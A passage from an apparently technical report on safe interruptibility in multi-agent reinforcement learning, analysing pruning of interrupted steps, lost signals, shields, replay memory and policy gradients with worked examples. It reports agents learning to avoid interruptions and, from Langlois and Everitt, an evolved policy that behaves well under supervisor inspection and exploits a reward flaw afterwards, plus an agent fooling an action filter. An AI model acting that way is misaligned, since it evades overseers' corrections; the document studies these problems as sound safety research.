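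The equality holds because, in the model, each agent either responds to a call or doesn't, and only then picks an action from its interruption policy or its base policy. If b wasn't interrupted, we know that it used its base policy, but nothing about which action that policy produced. The equality could fail if the operator could see b's chosen action before deciding whether to intervene.

Theorem 4 states that independent learners have dynamic safe interruptibility if they prune, use a neutral learning rule and explore enough. They still explore enough after pruning because the proof of Theorem 1 counts only steps in which no agent responds to the operator, and pruning keeps all of those steps. This also holds for the repaired schedule with 2m-th roots. The rest of the proof follows that of Theorem 2, except that the agent's own action replaces the joint action and Lemma 1 ensures that the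 data don't depend on θ.

### A reviewer's objection

One reviewer of the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues thought the proof of Lemma 1 contained a mistake. The proof splits the probability of a joint action without interruptions into two factors and moves the "no interruption" factor outside a sum over joint actions. The reviewer objected that this factor should depend on the joint action and so would have to stay inside the sum.

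There are two correct ways to split the probability, both for a given state, own action and set of tables:

P(a, Θ = 0) = P(Θ = 0) × P(a | Θ = 0)

P(a, Θ = 0) = P(a) × P(Θ = 0 | a)

The reviewer's condition applies to the second. The proof in the paper's appendix uses the first. Its last factor is already conditioned on "no interruption", so the other factor can move outside the sum.

The behaviour of b in the matching game confirms this. It is free in 10% of steps and picks 0 in 95% of those, so it is both free and picks 0 in 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 of all steps. The other calculation gives the same result, because b picks 0 in 9.5% of all steps and is free in every one of them (0.095 × 1 = 0.095). The reviewer would be right about a proof that mixed the two calculations and multiplied 0.1 by 0.095, which gives a result ten times too small.

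The lemma holds without the disputed lines. They show only that the probabilities of no interruption with each possible pair of reward and next state add up to P(Θ = 0). This is true by definition because every step has exactly one reward and one next state.

### Which steps to count

Theorem 4 holds only if t in the definition counts kept steps. If t counted all steps, the agents would not meet the definition, because the chance that a table changes depends on θ. In the matching game, the agents update their tables in 1% of steps at θ = 0.9 and in 25% at θ = 0.5. The theorem guarantees what an agent learns from a kept step, but not how many steps it keeps.

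The learning rate should also depend only on the number of kept steps. Suppose two agents use the repaired schedule with c′ = 1, the operator calls both at every step, and the learning rate is 1/n on the n-th visit to a state. The agents keep that visit with probability (1 − θ)² = 1/√n. If n counts all visits, the learning rates they apply add up to 1 + 1/2^1.5 + 1/3^1.5 + … ≈ 2.6 on average, however long they train. Q-learning's convergence theorem requires this sum to be infinite, because otherwise early rewards influence the estimates forever. Counting only kept visits makes the sum infinite.

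### The cost in data

If the operator interrupts each of m agents independently with probability q per step, the agents keep a fraction (1 − q)^m of their steps, where q is θ times the probability of a call.

| Number of agents | Chance of interruption per agent and step | Share of steps kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 37% |

The last row shows that a large fleet loses most of its data even if each member is rarely interrupted. A fleet loses less data when interruptions coincide. If an emergency stop halts all ten robots in a warehouse together in 10% of steps, they keep 90% of their data, compared with 35% if each robot is halted independently at the same rate.

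Pruning discards a larger share of steps as training proceeds because θ rises. If the operator calls every agent at every step, the repaired schedule with c′ = 1 keeps the n-th visit to a state with probability 1/√n, for any number of agents. Out of a million visits, the agents keep about 2 × √1,000,000 = 2,000, or 0.2%. Keeping ten times as many would take 100 times as many visits. Once θ reaches 1, the agents keep nothing from states in which the operator always interrupts someone.

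El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that agents could make up for some of the extra exploration by reusing stored experience more efficiently. They report no measurements of how much data is lost to pruning in practice.

### Do agents have to discard every interrupted step?

Another reviewer called the pruning mechanism "overly strong". This is partly right, because an agent doesn't need to discard steps in which the operator interrupted only that agent. The other agents followed their base policies in those steps, so the agent's own forced action is as harmless as it is for a single Q-learner. The argument for Lemma 1 still works if "nobody was interrupted" becomes "nobody else was interrupted".

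The share of kept steps then rises from (1 − q)^m to (1 − q)^(m−1). For two agents at q = 0.9, 10% of steps are kept instead of 1%. The gain is smaller for ten agents at q = 0.1, from 35% to 39%. The signal would also have to indicate to each agent whether any other agent was interrupted.

The extra data may not be very useful, because they mostly concern the action that the operator forces. In the matching game, the operator made a pick 0 in every extra step that a keeps. Assuming a also prefers 0, its entry for 1 still receives data from only 0.05% of all steps, as with full pruning.

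Agents could also ignore interruptions that can't affect them. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each interrupted once in 1,000 steps, a car whose rewards and next states depend on only ten others would keep 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% of its data instead of 37%. The designer would need to know which cars affect each car's rewards and next states.

Keeping an interrupted step when the agent would have taken the forced action anyway also causes a bias. When b prefers 0, the operator forces it to pick 1 in 90% of steps, and in 5% of those b would have picked 1 by itself. Keeping them adds 4.5% of all steps to the 10% in which b is free. Because b picks 1 in every added step, the share of kept steps in which b picks 0 falls from 95% to 9.5/14.5 ≈ 66%.

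### Who sends the signal?

El Mhamdi and colleagues call the signal realistic because the environment already sends each agent a reward and a new state, and could send one more bit in the same way. This is easy in a simulator, where one program runs all the agents and can record which ones it has overridden. For vehicles on a road, someone has to build a channel to carry the signal.

The published conclusion is more cautious. In it, El Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that agents can be safely interruptible without any communication, so they write that cars would need "global norms of communications", which answers the reviewer's point about different brands. But they also recommend dynamic safe interruptibility as the right notion for systems that do not communicate. These statements are consistent only if "do not communicate" means that agents don't share their actions or tables, since pruning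 requires them to share at least one bit per step.

If a car's learning program sent the interruption bit, a fault in that program could keep it from reporting interruptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers place shutdown and override mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges, so that the agent can't tamper with them. Because the override mechanism carries out the interruption, it could also send the bit.

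### Lost, late and false signals

The theorem assumes that every signal arrives. When interruptions are frequent, even a small loss rate causes a large bias. Suppose both agents in the matching game prefer 0, and a misses 1% of the signals and treats silence as "no interruption". In a million steps, a picks 0 as follows:

| | Steps in which a picks 0 | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent interrupted | 9,500 | 9,025 |
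| At least one interrupted | 985,500 | 85,500 |
| Interrupted, but signal lost (1%) | 9,855 | 855 |

Agent a keeps the first and last rows, so its entry for 0 settles at (9,025 + 855)/(9,500 + 9,855) ≈ 0.51 instead of 0.95. It still prefers 0 at this loss rate, but by the same calculation it would switch to 1 if it missed more than about 3.5% of the signals. With ten agents at q = 0.1, missing 1% of the signals would contaminate only about 2% of the kept data.

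Recent studies of unreliable communication don't settle how well pruning would work in practice. In tests of *HALight* (2026), a system of learning traffic lights, average travel time changed by less than about 0.6 seconds when lights lost up to half of the messages from their neighbours or received them up to five steps late. But the lights were trained with perfect communication and faced these faults only afterwards, whereas pruning needs the signal during training. The tests also replaced lost information with zeros. In an interruption signal, a zero would mean that nobody was interrupted, so learners would keep steps they should prune.

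*Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to the problem, because its agents still learned well when up to 60% of the connections between pairs of agents failed temporarily. Those connections carried messages that help agents learn and coordinate, so losing one leaves an agent with less information. A lost interruption signal instead adds misleading data to the agent's estimates.

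A simple remedy is for each agent to send an "all clear" after every step in which it wasn't interrupted, and for the others to discard any step for which an all clear is missing. Lost messages then reduce the usable data but cause no bias, as long as the losses don't depend on what happened in the step. If each of ten agents needs nine messages and each message arrives with probability 0.9, an agent keeps only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of the steps it could otherwise have used.

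Agents could also guess the missing signals. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) trains prediction models for teams with unreliable communication, emphasizing what matters for the agents' policies. In pruning, however, wrongly guessing "no interruption" is as harmful as losing the signal, so discarding the step is safer.

Late signals are easier to handle because Q-learning can learn from old data, so an agent can store each step until its signal arrives. But the signals need time stamps. If a applied each signal to the following step in the matching game, pruning would achieve nothing and a's entry for 0 would return to 0.095, because interruptions there are independent from one step to the next. If Adam brakes for 20 steps at a time, the same mistake mislabels only the first step of each interruption and the first step after it.

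Accidental false alarms only waste data, but someone who chose when to send them could delete particular experiences from the agents' records. Åslund studies a related threat for a single agent, an adversary who makes one state look like another. In Åslund's example, the agent mistakes a state where nobody can interrupt it for one where somebody can, and takes an action that traps it there. Åslund leaves open the case of several agents and operators, including how many copies of the operator are needed to withstand a given adversary.

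### Learners that use the interrupted steps

In the matching game, a model of the interruptions, which one reviewer asked about, could replace the signal. Agent a earns 0.095 on average for picking 0. If it knows that the operator calls at every step, that θ is 0.9 and that b then picks 1, it can solve

0.095 = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × x

and find x = 0.95, the average reward when b is free. But this correction multiplies every error by ten. If a believes that θ is 0.95, it gets x = 0.095/0.05 = 1.9, which is impossible in a game where the highest reward is 1. Random variation grows too. Even with the correct θ, a would need about 1.7 times as many steps as with full pruning to estimate the value equally well, although it discards nothing. The update also uses θ, so the rule isn't neutral and Theorem 4 doesn't apply.

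Research on faulty teammates aims to have agents learn from disruptions, which pruning prevents. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) simulates random crashes during training so that the other agents learn to cope with them. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) selects when to make agents malfunction and proves that its method converges to an equilibrium under standard assumptions.

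If an operator stops one of two robots carrying a crate, the other should know how to put its end down safely. A robot that discards every interrupted step never learns this from interruptions.

*Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024) also gives the learners a signal, but as an input. In its example, three simulated predators chase a prey, and any predator may lose its ability to move, see and communicate. Each agent's observation includes whether each teammate is normal, out of communication range or faulty. The neural networks learn how much attention to give a faulty teammate, and training concentrates on the steps that are hardest for the networks, which are often those after a fault.

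Telling a learner when another agent is being interrupted can bring back the original problem. Suppose Bob's car knows at the start of each step whether Adam has taken over his own car, which he does in half of the steps when Bob's car keeps back. With γ = 0.9, keeping back is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 when Adam's car is driving itself and 0.2 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.5 when Adam is braking. The average is 6.9, but staying close is worth 7, so Bob's car still tailgates. It now has separate values for the two situations, but its plans still depend on how often Adam will brake. Langlois and Everitt call the single-agent version of this an adversarial state incentive, a preference for states in which overrides restrict the agent less.

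*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes giving a single agent a simulated continuation in which it still seems to act and earn reward, instead of switching off its learning during an interruption. The agent loses no reward, so it has no reason to avoid the button. To protect Bob's car this way, designers would have to simulate how Adam's car would have driven if he had not interrupted it, and show the result to Bob's car while it follows a real car that is braking.

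Keeping two tables would be simpler. Bob's car could use one table for uninterrupted steps, updating it only from those steps and taking next-state values from the same table. It could use the other while Adam is in control, if it learns of this before it has to act. The first table would hold the values that pruning produces, which favour keeping back, and the second would preserve what the car learns about driving behind Adam. Shi and colleagues consider a similar design for faults, with separate data and networks for before and after a fault, but reject it as cumbersome.

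## Operators who react to what agents do: when pruning creates a bias

Pruning works for Adam because he decides whether to brake by looking at his speed and the gap behind him. Both cars observe these too, and he decides before either car chooses its next action. Theorem 4 depends on this order, and it also assumes that the agents observe the full state and that pruning removes only the interrupted steps. The remaining data are a biased sample if the operator waits to see what an agent is about to do or reacts to a danger that the agents can't detect, or if the designer discards more than the interrupted steps.

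### Deleting whole episodes

Agents often train in episodes, which end and then start again from the beginning. Some algorithms, including many policy-gradient methods, learn from the total reward of an episode, so a designer might delete every episode that contains an interruption. This wastes data and can change which action looks best. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being interrupted and an episode has 100 steps, only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of episodes remain.

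El Mhamdi and colleagues refer readers to an online example of this problem. In an equivalent version, an agent chooses between actions a and b. After b, the next step gives a reward of 1/2. After a, the agent is equally likely to reach a good state, with a reward of 2/3, or a bad state, with a reward of 0. The average reward for a is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/3, so b is better.

Now suppose the operator always interrupts the agent in the bad state, and the designer deletes those episodes. The agent earned 2/3 in every remaining episode where it chose a, so it learns to prefer a. The operator then has to interrupt it in half of its episodes, but would never have needed to interrupt an agent that chose b.

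The mistake doesn't require the operator to interrupt every time. If the designer deletes a share d of the episodes that reach the bad state, the surviving episodes with a pay on average

(1/2 × 2/3) / (1 − d/2)

This is above 1/2 when d is above 2/3. If the operator calls for an interruption on every visit to the bad state, d equals θ, so the agent could choose correctly early in training and switch to a as θ rises.

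Deleting episodes breaks the assumption that pruning removes only interrupted steps. The step into the bad state was not interrupted, because the operator intervened only afterwards. An agent that prunes single steps keeps it and correctly values a at 1/3. Deleting the episode discards that step because of where it led, but Lemma 2 requires pruning to be independent of the next state, given the current state and the joint action. In their appendix, El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an agent whose data omit every step into some state learns that it can never get there.

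Even with single-step pruning, if θ were 1 in the bad state, that state's entries would stay at their initial values. If those values are 1 and γ = 0.9, the step after a would appear to be worth 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.78.

### Blocking an action that an agent has chosen

A person with a hand near the steering wheel may wait to intervene until the car starts to turn the wrong way.

Consider the matching game again, in which agents a and b earn 1 if they pick the same number. Agent b picks 0 half the time, and the operator stops it in 80% of those attempts. The agents discard every step in which this happens. Out of 100 steps, the following remain:

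| b's choice | Attempts | Stopped | Surviving | Surviving, with each 0 counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

In the steps that remain after pruning, b picks 0 only 10 times out of 60. If a is an independent learner, its entry for 0 settles at 0.17 and its entry for 1 at 0.83, although both should be 0.5. Pruning barely helps here, because without it a's entry for 0 settles at 0.10 if the operator forces b to pick 1 whenever it stops b.

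If the operator responds with probability θ, b picks 0 in a share (1 − θ)/(2 − θ) of the steps left after pruning. This share is a third for θ = 0.5 and a sixth for θ = 0.8, so the data still depend on θ. Lemma 1 fails because the absence of an interruption is now evidence about b's action. The reward is still independent of interruptions given both agents' actions, so Lemma 2 holds. A joint-action learner avoids the problem because it records rewards separately for b's 0s and 1s.

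### Correcting the sample with weights

When b picks 0, one attempt in five survives pruning, so each surviving 0 can be given a weight of 5. Agent a's entry for 0 is then (10 × 5)/(10 × 5 + 50) = 0.5, which is the correct value. In general, the weight is 1 divided by the probability that the operator lets the action through.

Agent a can't observe b's choice, so the interruption signal would have to include the weight. Whoever sets the weight also needs to know how often the operator blocks the action. If the rate is 80% but they believe it is 90%, they use a weight of 10, and a's entry for 0 becomes 100/150 ≈ 0.67. If they believe it is 70%, the weight is 3.3 and the entry is 0.40.

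Weighting the steps also makes the estimate less precise. The 60 surviving steps give an estimate about as precise as one from 33 uninterrupted steps. If the operator blocked 98% of attempts, 51 steps would survive, but the estimate would be only as precise as one from four uninterrupted steps.

Alternatively, the agents could randomly discard 80% of the steps in which b picked 1. That leaves 10 steps for each of b's choices, so a's estimates are correct again, though based on less data. The update rule then doesn't need weights that depend on θ, and the argument behind Theorem 4 applies to the remaining steps.

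Neither method works if the operator blocks every attempt, because no steps with a 0 remain and no weight can make up for their absence. The missing experience has to come from another source. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a single agent with the same difficulty. A program learns from the agent's data which actions to allow, so the agent sometimes has to try actions outside the allowed set, which reduces safety somewhat.

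### Dangers that only the operator can see

Suppose that a warehouse robot can cross a yard, which pays 1 if the yard is clear and −1 if there is ice. Both conditions are equally likely. The operator can see the ice and stops 90% of the icy crossings, but the robot's sensors can't detect it. Out of 100 attempts, 50 clear crossings and 5 icy ones survive, with an average reward of

(50 × 1 − 5 × 1) / 55 ≈ 0.82

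The true average reward for crossing is 0. If waiting gives a reward of 0.5, the robot learns to cross, even though crossing gives less reward on average than waiting once the operator is gone. The robot's estimate gets worse as the operator stops more of the icy crossings. It is 0.33 when the operator stops half of them and 0.98 when the operator stops 99%.

The assumption that the robot fully observes the state fails here. If the robot could detect the ice, it would have separate entries for clear and icy conditions and learn the correct value for each. Because it can't, the outcome of a crossing is related to the chance of an interruption in a way that the robot can't detect from its data, so Lemma 2 does not hold.

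Keeping the interrupted steps doesn't help, because a single Q-learner would record them under the action it was forced to take, such as waiting, and its entry for crossing would still settle at 0.82. So Q-learning's protection against an agent's own interruptions depends on the agent seeing whatever the operator reacts to, too. The same is true of joint-action learners, as the example of Adam braking on snow showed.

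Counting each surviving icy crossing ten times gives the correct average, (50 − 5 × 10)/100 = 0. The system can do this if those crossings survived because the robot ignored the operator's calls, which can be recorded. If they survived because the operator overlooked the ice, nobody knows which crossings to count ten times. A better sensor avoids this problem. Telling the robot about each call before it acts would also separate the two conditions, but the robot could then plan around the operator, as Bob's car did.

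### What the overridden agent learns

Blocking agent b's choices misled agent a, but it doesn't necessarily mislead b, because Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa ignore changes to an agent's own actions. Langlois and Everitt prove that this holds even if the changes depend on the agent's entire policy, as long as the agent still executes every action infinitely often in every state.

Langlois and Everitt test this with a supervisor who can abort the agent's task. The agent chooses whether to do the task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task as intended earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real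 task and the agent gets −3.

The four algorithms each learned the same policy in all 100 training runs:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Repaired Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Original Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

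The averages follow from the rewards. The average for Q-learning, for example, is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

Original Sarsa takes future modifications into account when it values a state, so it learns to give reality a low value. But it rates its current action as if nobody would modify it, so it still tries to exploit the flaw once there. The evolution strategy tries whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. It found one that behaves well under inspection and exploits the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt use the term "adversarial policy incentive" for a preference for policies that avoid modification of the current action. They also mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter.

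They argue that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa are preferable here, despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see that the reward is flawed. This is a good argument for training under supervision, but it assumes that someone corrects the reward before supervision ends. Otherwise, the Q-learner will exploit the flaw once nobody stops it.

### Shields in multi-agent training

Programs called shields can also override agents. A shield checks the actions that agents propose and replaces unsafe ones before they take effect, so it resembles an operator who blocks a chosen action every time. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduced shields for teams of learners. Its central shield checks the joint action and, if it is unsafe, changes as few agents' actions as possible.

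In their example, a blue and an orange agent are next to each other in a corridor. The blue agent stays where it is and the orange one tries to move into its cell. The shield makes the orange agent stay too. Both agents receive the reward for what actually happened, and the orange agent also receives a penalty of 1. The blue agent gets no sign that only the shield prevented a collision. If it is an independent learner, it learns as though the orange agent would never run into it.

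Shielded agents never collided during training in two navigation tasks with four agents. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in the first task and about 14,419 times in the second, though they earned higher rewards in the second. With two agents, a central shield also shortened the routes in three of four mazes. Penalties alone were less effective. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the penalty for a collision, independent Q-learners still collided, and in two mazes they stopped trying to reach their targets. The comparison doesn't include agents that trained with a shield and then worked without one.

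### What to tell a learner after an override

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four kinds of data that a single agent can learn from after an override:

- the action it proposed, with the reward for the action that replaced it
- the same, with a penalty for having proposed an unsafe action
- the action that was executed, with its reward
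- both the penalized proposal and the executed action

An experiment compared these options on a simulated quadrotor, using five algorithms with ten training runs each. Learning from the agent's proposed action, with a penalty when the safety program overrode it, gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides. Learning from the executed action helped only when the safety program picked the safe action closest to the agent's proposal, and it reduced performance when the program picked a safe action at random.

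Penalizing an agent for overrides is the opposite of safe interruptibility, because it teaches the agent to avoid them. Such a penalty is reasonable for a shield that intervenes only when an action is unsafe. But with an operator like Adam, who also brakes for reasons unrelated to what Bob's car did, it would give the agents another incentive to prevent interruptions.

The penalty also works less well if the shield later disappears. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots with a safety filter, which changes unsafe actions as little as possible, and then removed it. The robots had to cross an area with obstacles and had trained in teams of three:

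| What the robots learned from | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Robots that reached their goal, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Proposed actions, with safety penalties | 44.0% | 11.4% | not given |
| Executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Executed actions and advice from the filter | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |

The robots in the first row had learned that unsafe proposals were harmless, because the filter had always corrected them. The penalties in the second row made the robots so cautious that few reached their goals. For the third row, Gadipudi and colleagues used implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that evaluates only actions found in the data. This removed most collisions in teams of three, but none in the crowded test with 16 robots. The robots had no experience of near-collisions because the filter had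 prevented them during training.

No weighting could have filled this gap. Gadipudi and colleagues instead generated artificial states in which robots were about to collide, computed what the filter would do there, and trained the robots to imitate it. This advice made the largest difference in the crowded test. Robots that learned from proposed actions and received the advice collided in 13% of episodes. Those that only imitated the filter collided in 2%, but fewer of them reached their goals.

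Gadipudi and colleagues also prove, for robots that control their velocity directly, that accurate imitation limits the probability of a collision. The proof assumes that the artificial states cover every situation the robots reach without the filter. Weighting similarly needs at least some data on every action that matters. The designer can choose the artificial states freely, but needs a filter that includes a model of how the robots move.

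### Preventing unsafe choices in advance

Another type of shield hides unsafe actions before the agents choose, so the agents always execute what they propose. This is harder with several agents, because one agent's safe actions can depend on another's choice. In an example from *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), two agents each pick 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both picking 1. The team earns most when the first agent picks 1 and the second picks 0. If each agent may only take actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to pick 0, and the team loses its best option.

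Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts. If the second agent commits to picking 0, the first can safely pick 1. Before training, a program checks many sets of commitments for safety. The agents then try the safe sets and favour those that bring the highest rewards. In three of the six test environments, separate shields could not enforce the chosen safety rule without such commitments. In the other three, where ordinary separate shields were possible, adding commitments raised rewards. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also reports teams that avoided all collisions and still reached their targets, in settings where each agent sees only part of the state.

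Under a contract, an independent learner still learns about partners whose choices the shield restricts. The first agent's estimates are correct as long as the second keeps its commitment. If the designers later remove the shields, those estimates don't cover cases where the second agent picks 1.

Designers can reduce this dependence by letting agents gain experience before the restrictions begin. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) keeps the safety filter off for the first half of training and increases the required distance between agents from zero, so that the agents don't become too cautious. This schedule resembles a θ that starts low and rises, and it has the same drawback that agents have to make dangerous mistakes early on.

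## Teams of neural networks: training methods without a guarantee

The proof of Theorem 2 relies on each update changing only one entry of a table. Most practical problems have too many states for a table, so designers use a neural network to compute the values from the state. An update adjusts the network's weights, which changes the values of many other states too.

### Why it matters where interruptions lead

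Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting anywhere, 1 for carrying a crate on the level floor, and 0.2 for carrying one on a ramp. Only immediate rewards count, and the robot tries both tasks equally often in both places. Its network is too small to tell the floor from the ramp, so it learns a single value for carrying. Without interruptions, the robot moves from the floor to the ramp with probability 0.05 per step and back with probability 0.2, so it spends 0.05/0.25 = 20% of its time on the ramp. The value of carrying settles at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, which is higher than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot prefers carrying.

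Now an operator calls for an interruption in 20% of steps, chosen at random, to send the robot to the ramp and clear the aisle. The value of carrying then depends on θ:

| θ | Time on the ramp | Value of carrying | Preferred task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.84 | carrying |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.64 | carrying |
| 1 | 60% | 0.52 | sorting |

A table would have separate entries of 1 and 0.2 for any value of θ. Pruning doesn't help the network, because the data still includes the steps after an interruption, when the robot is still on the ramp.

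One reviewer of the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues asked what the biggest obstacle was to extending the analysis beyond tables. In this example, the obstacle is that the second condition of the definition no longer determines where learning settles. The condition still holds if we replace "table" with "weights", because the next weights depend only on the current weights, the state, the action and what the environment returns. But steps on the floor raise the shared value and steps on the ramp lower it, so it settles where the two effects balance, which depends on how often the robot is in each place.

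Larger networks can distinguish a floor from a ramp, but when they can't fit every state exactly, they still reduce the error in some states by increasing it in others. Q-learning with a neural network also has no general proof of convergence, and in some known examples its value estimates grow without limit.

### Replaying steps far from an interruption

El Mhamdi and colleagues warn in their conclusion that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push agents into. They suggest using a replay memory, a store of past steps that the learner repeatedly samples for training. The learner would sample a step more often if no agent had been interrupted for a long time before it. They write that this is "likely to solve this issue", but they don't test it.

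It works for the robot. With θ at 1, suppose the robot trains only on steps that follow at least ten uninterrupted ones. By then it has usually left the ramp, so only 22% of these steps take place there. The value of carrying is then 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.2 ≈ 0.82, close to the 0.84 it would have without an operator. However, only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the pruned data qualify.

Long gaps between interruptions are much rarer in a large fleet. In the fleet of 1,000 cars that keeps 37% of its steps after pruning, only about one step in 22,000 follows ten uninterrupted steps in a row. The proposal gives these steps more weight instead of discarding the others, which wastes less data but removes less of the bias.

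The proposal also has a drawback when operators intervene in particular states. For example, if operators stop the robots whenever someone walks onto the floor, there will be almost no one on the floor during steps far from any interruption. A network trained mainly on those steps would be least accurate in the situations that led to the stops.

### Replay memory with several learners

Replay memory causes problems when several agents learn together, even if no operator interrupts them. When the other agents change their behaviour, an independent learner's stored steps describe an environment that no longer exists. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) proposed two remedies in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

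One method weights each stored step by the probability that the other agents would take the same actions now, divided by the probability when the step happened. The other adds a "fingerprint" to the network's input, consisting of the exploration rate ε and the number of training rounds so far, so that the network can learn different values for different stages of training.

They tested both remedies in the video game StarCraft, with three or five soldiers fighting an equal number of computer-controlled opponents. A separate learner controlled each soldier and saw only part of the map. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and ε fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. Plain replay did better than no replay in every setting. For networks without a memory of earlier observations, the fingerprint improved results dramatically and the weights only slightly. With recurrent networks, which have such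 a memory, neither remedy helped in the three-soldier task. These networks could partly infer the stage of training from how random the soldiers' moves looked.

The weights could also correct for interruptions. In the matching game, suppose b's base policy picks 0 with probability 0.95, but with θ at 0.9 it actually picks 0 in only 9.5% of steps. The weight for a step in which b picked 0 is 0.95/0.095 = 10, and for a step in which it picked 1 it is 0.05/0.905 ≈ 0.055. Agent a's value for 0 is then

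(0.095 × 10) / (0.095 × 10 + 0.905 × 0.055) ≈ 0.95

as it would be without interruptions. Foerster and colleagues capped their weights at 2 to limit random variation, and with that cap the value would be about 0.79. This is still high enough for a to prefer 0. But the memory has to record the probability of b's action with the operator's influence included. If it records only the base policy's probabilities, and that policy hasn't changed, every weight is 1 and nothing is corrected.

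A designer might also add θ to the fingerprint. The network would then learn how values change with θ, the dependence that dynamic safe interruptibility rules out. The designer could evaluate the network at θ = 0, but it would have to extrapolate if training never used a θ that low.

Replay also causes a problem for the definition, because even a joint-action learner with a table fails the second condition if it replays old steps. The entries it updates depend on what is in its memory, which θ has influenced. This is harmless for a table, since the values still converge to the same numbers. An extended definition would have to hold the memory's contents fixed as well.

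### Policy gradients

Many current methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. These policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it earned more than expected and less likely if it earned less. The difference between what the action earned and what was expected is its advantage. Most policy-gradient methods are on-policy, so they learn from steps generated by the current policy and then discard them.

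With only two actions, what matters is how much more one earns than the other. In the matching game, suppose b's base policy again picks 0 with probability 0.95. Without interruptions, a's advantage for 0 over 1 is 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90. With θ at 0.9 it is

0.095 − 0.905 = −0.81

so a learns to pick 1. Ignoring the steps in which a itself was interrupted changes nothing, because the operator interrupts b just as often in the others. In general the advantage is 0.9 − 1.9θ, which turns negative at θ ≈ 0.47, the threshold at which the Q-learners lost their coordination.

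Pruning every step in which either agent was interrupted restores the +0.90. This is harder in longer tasks because many policy-gradient methods evaluate an action by the sum of the rewards that follow it. If 5% of steps are interrupted at random and the sum covers 20 steps, only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the sums are free of interruptions. Keeping only those sums has the same effect as deleting whole episodes, which can make a risky action look good. A method that uses only the next reward and estimates the rest with a value network can prune single steps.

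The reviewer who asked about networks also called the lack of an analysis for on-policy methods a major omission, and wondered whether strong entropy regularization might help. This technique adds a bonus for random behaviour, which helps with infinite exploration but doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the bonus is so strong that agent a would pick action 0 71% of the time without interruptions. With b interrupted as before, a picks action 0 31% of the time, so it still comes to prefer action 1.

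### Masking an agent's own interrupted steps

Conrad and colleagues trained their drone with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in one update. PPO also trains a critic, a value network that estimates how much reward to expect. During an override, the drone's network keeps outputting actions that the drone doesn't carry out, so Conrad and colleagues set the advantage to zero in those steps. This way, the network gets no credit or blame for what a supervisor did.

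The critic was not masked, so it estimates future reward with the overrides included. The steps before an override are still used to train the policy, and their advantages include the reward lost during the override. With an operator like Adam, who intervenes only in certain situations, a drone trained this way could learn to avoid those situations. The drones had little opportunity to learn this in these experiments, because a random schedule fixed the timing of each override at the start of the episode.

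The drone's network was recurrent, and overrides also disturbed its memory. When the researchers copied the memory of an interrupted drone into one that had flown the same route without interruption, the collision rate rose by 4.6%. Clearing the memory after each override made collisions more frequent. Results were better when the researchers gave the network an input at every step showing whether a supervisor had replaced its last action. In the standard test, the best of three such designs reduced collisions after an override by 74% and missions that failed because of an override by 69%.

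Pruning doesn't address this kind of influence. If agent a's network is recurrent, agent b's forced moves enter the network's memory and affect a's later choices, even if a discards the interrupted steps from its training data.

### Shared critics

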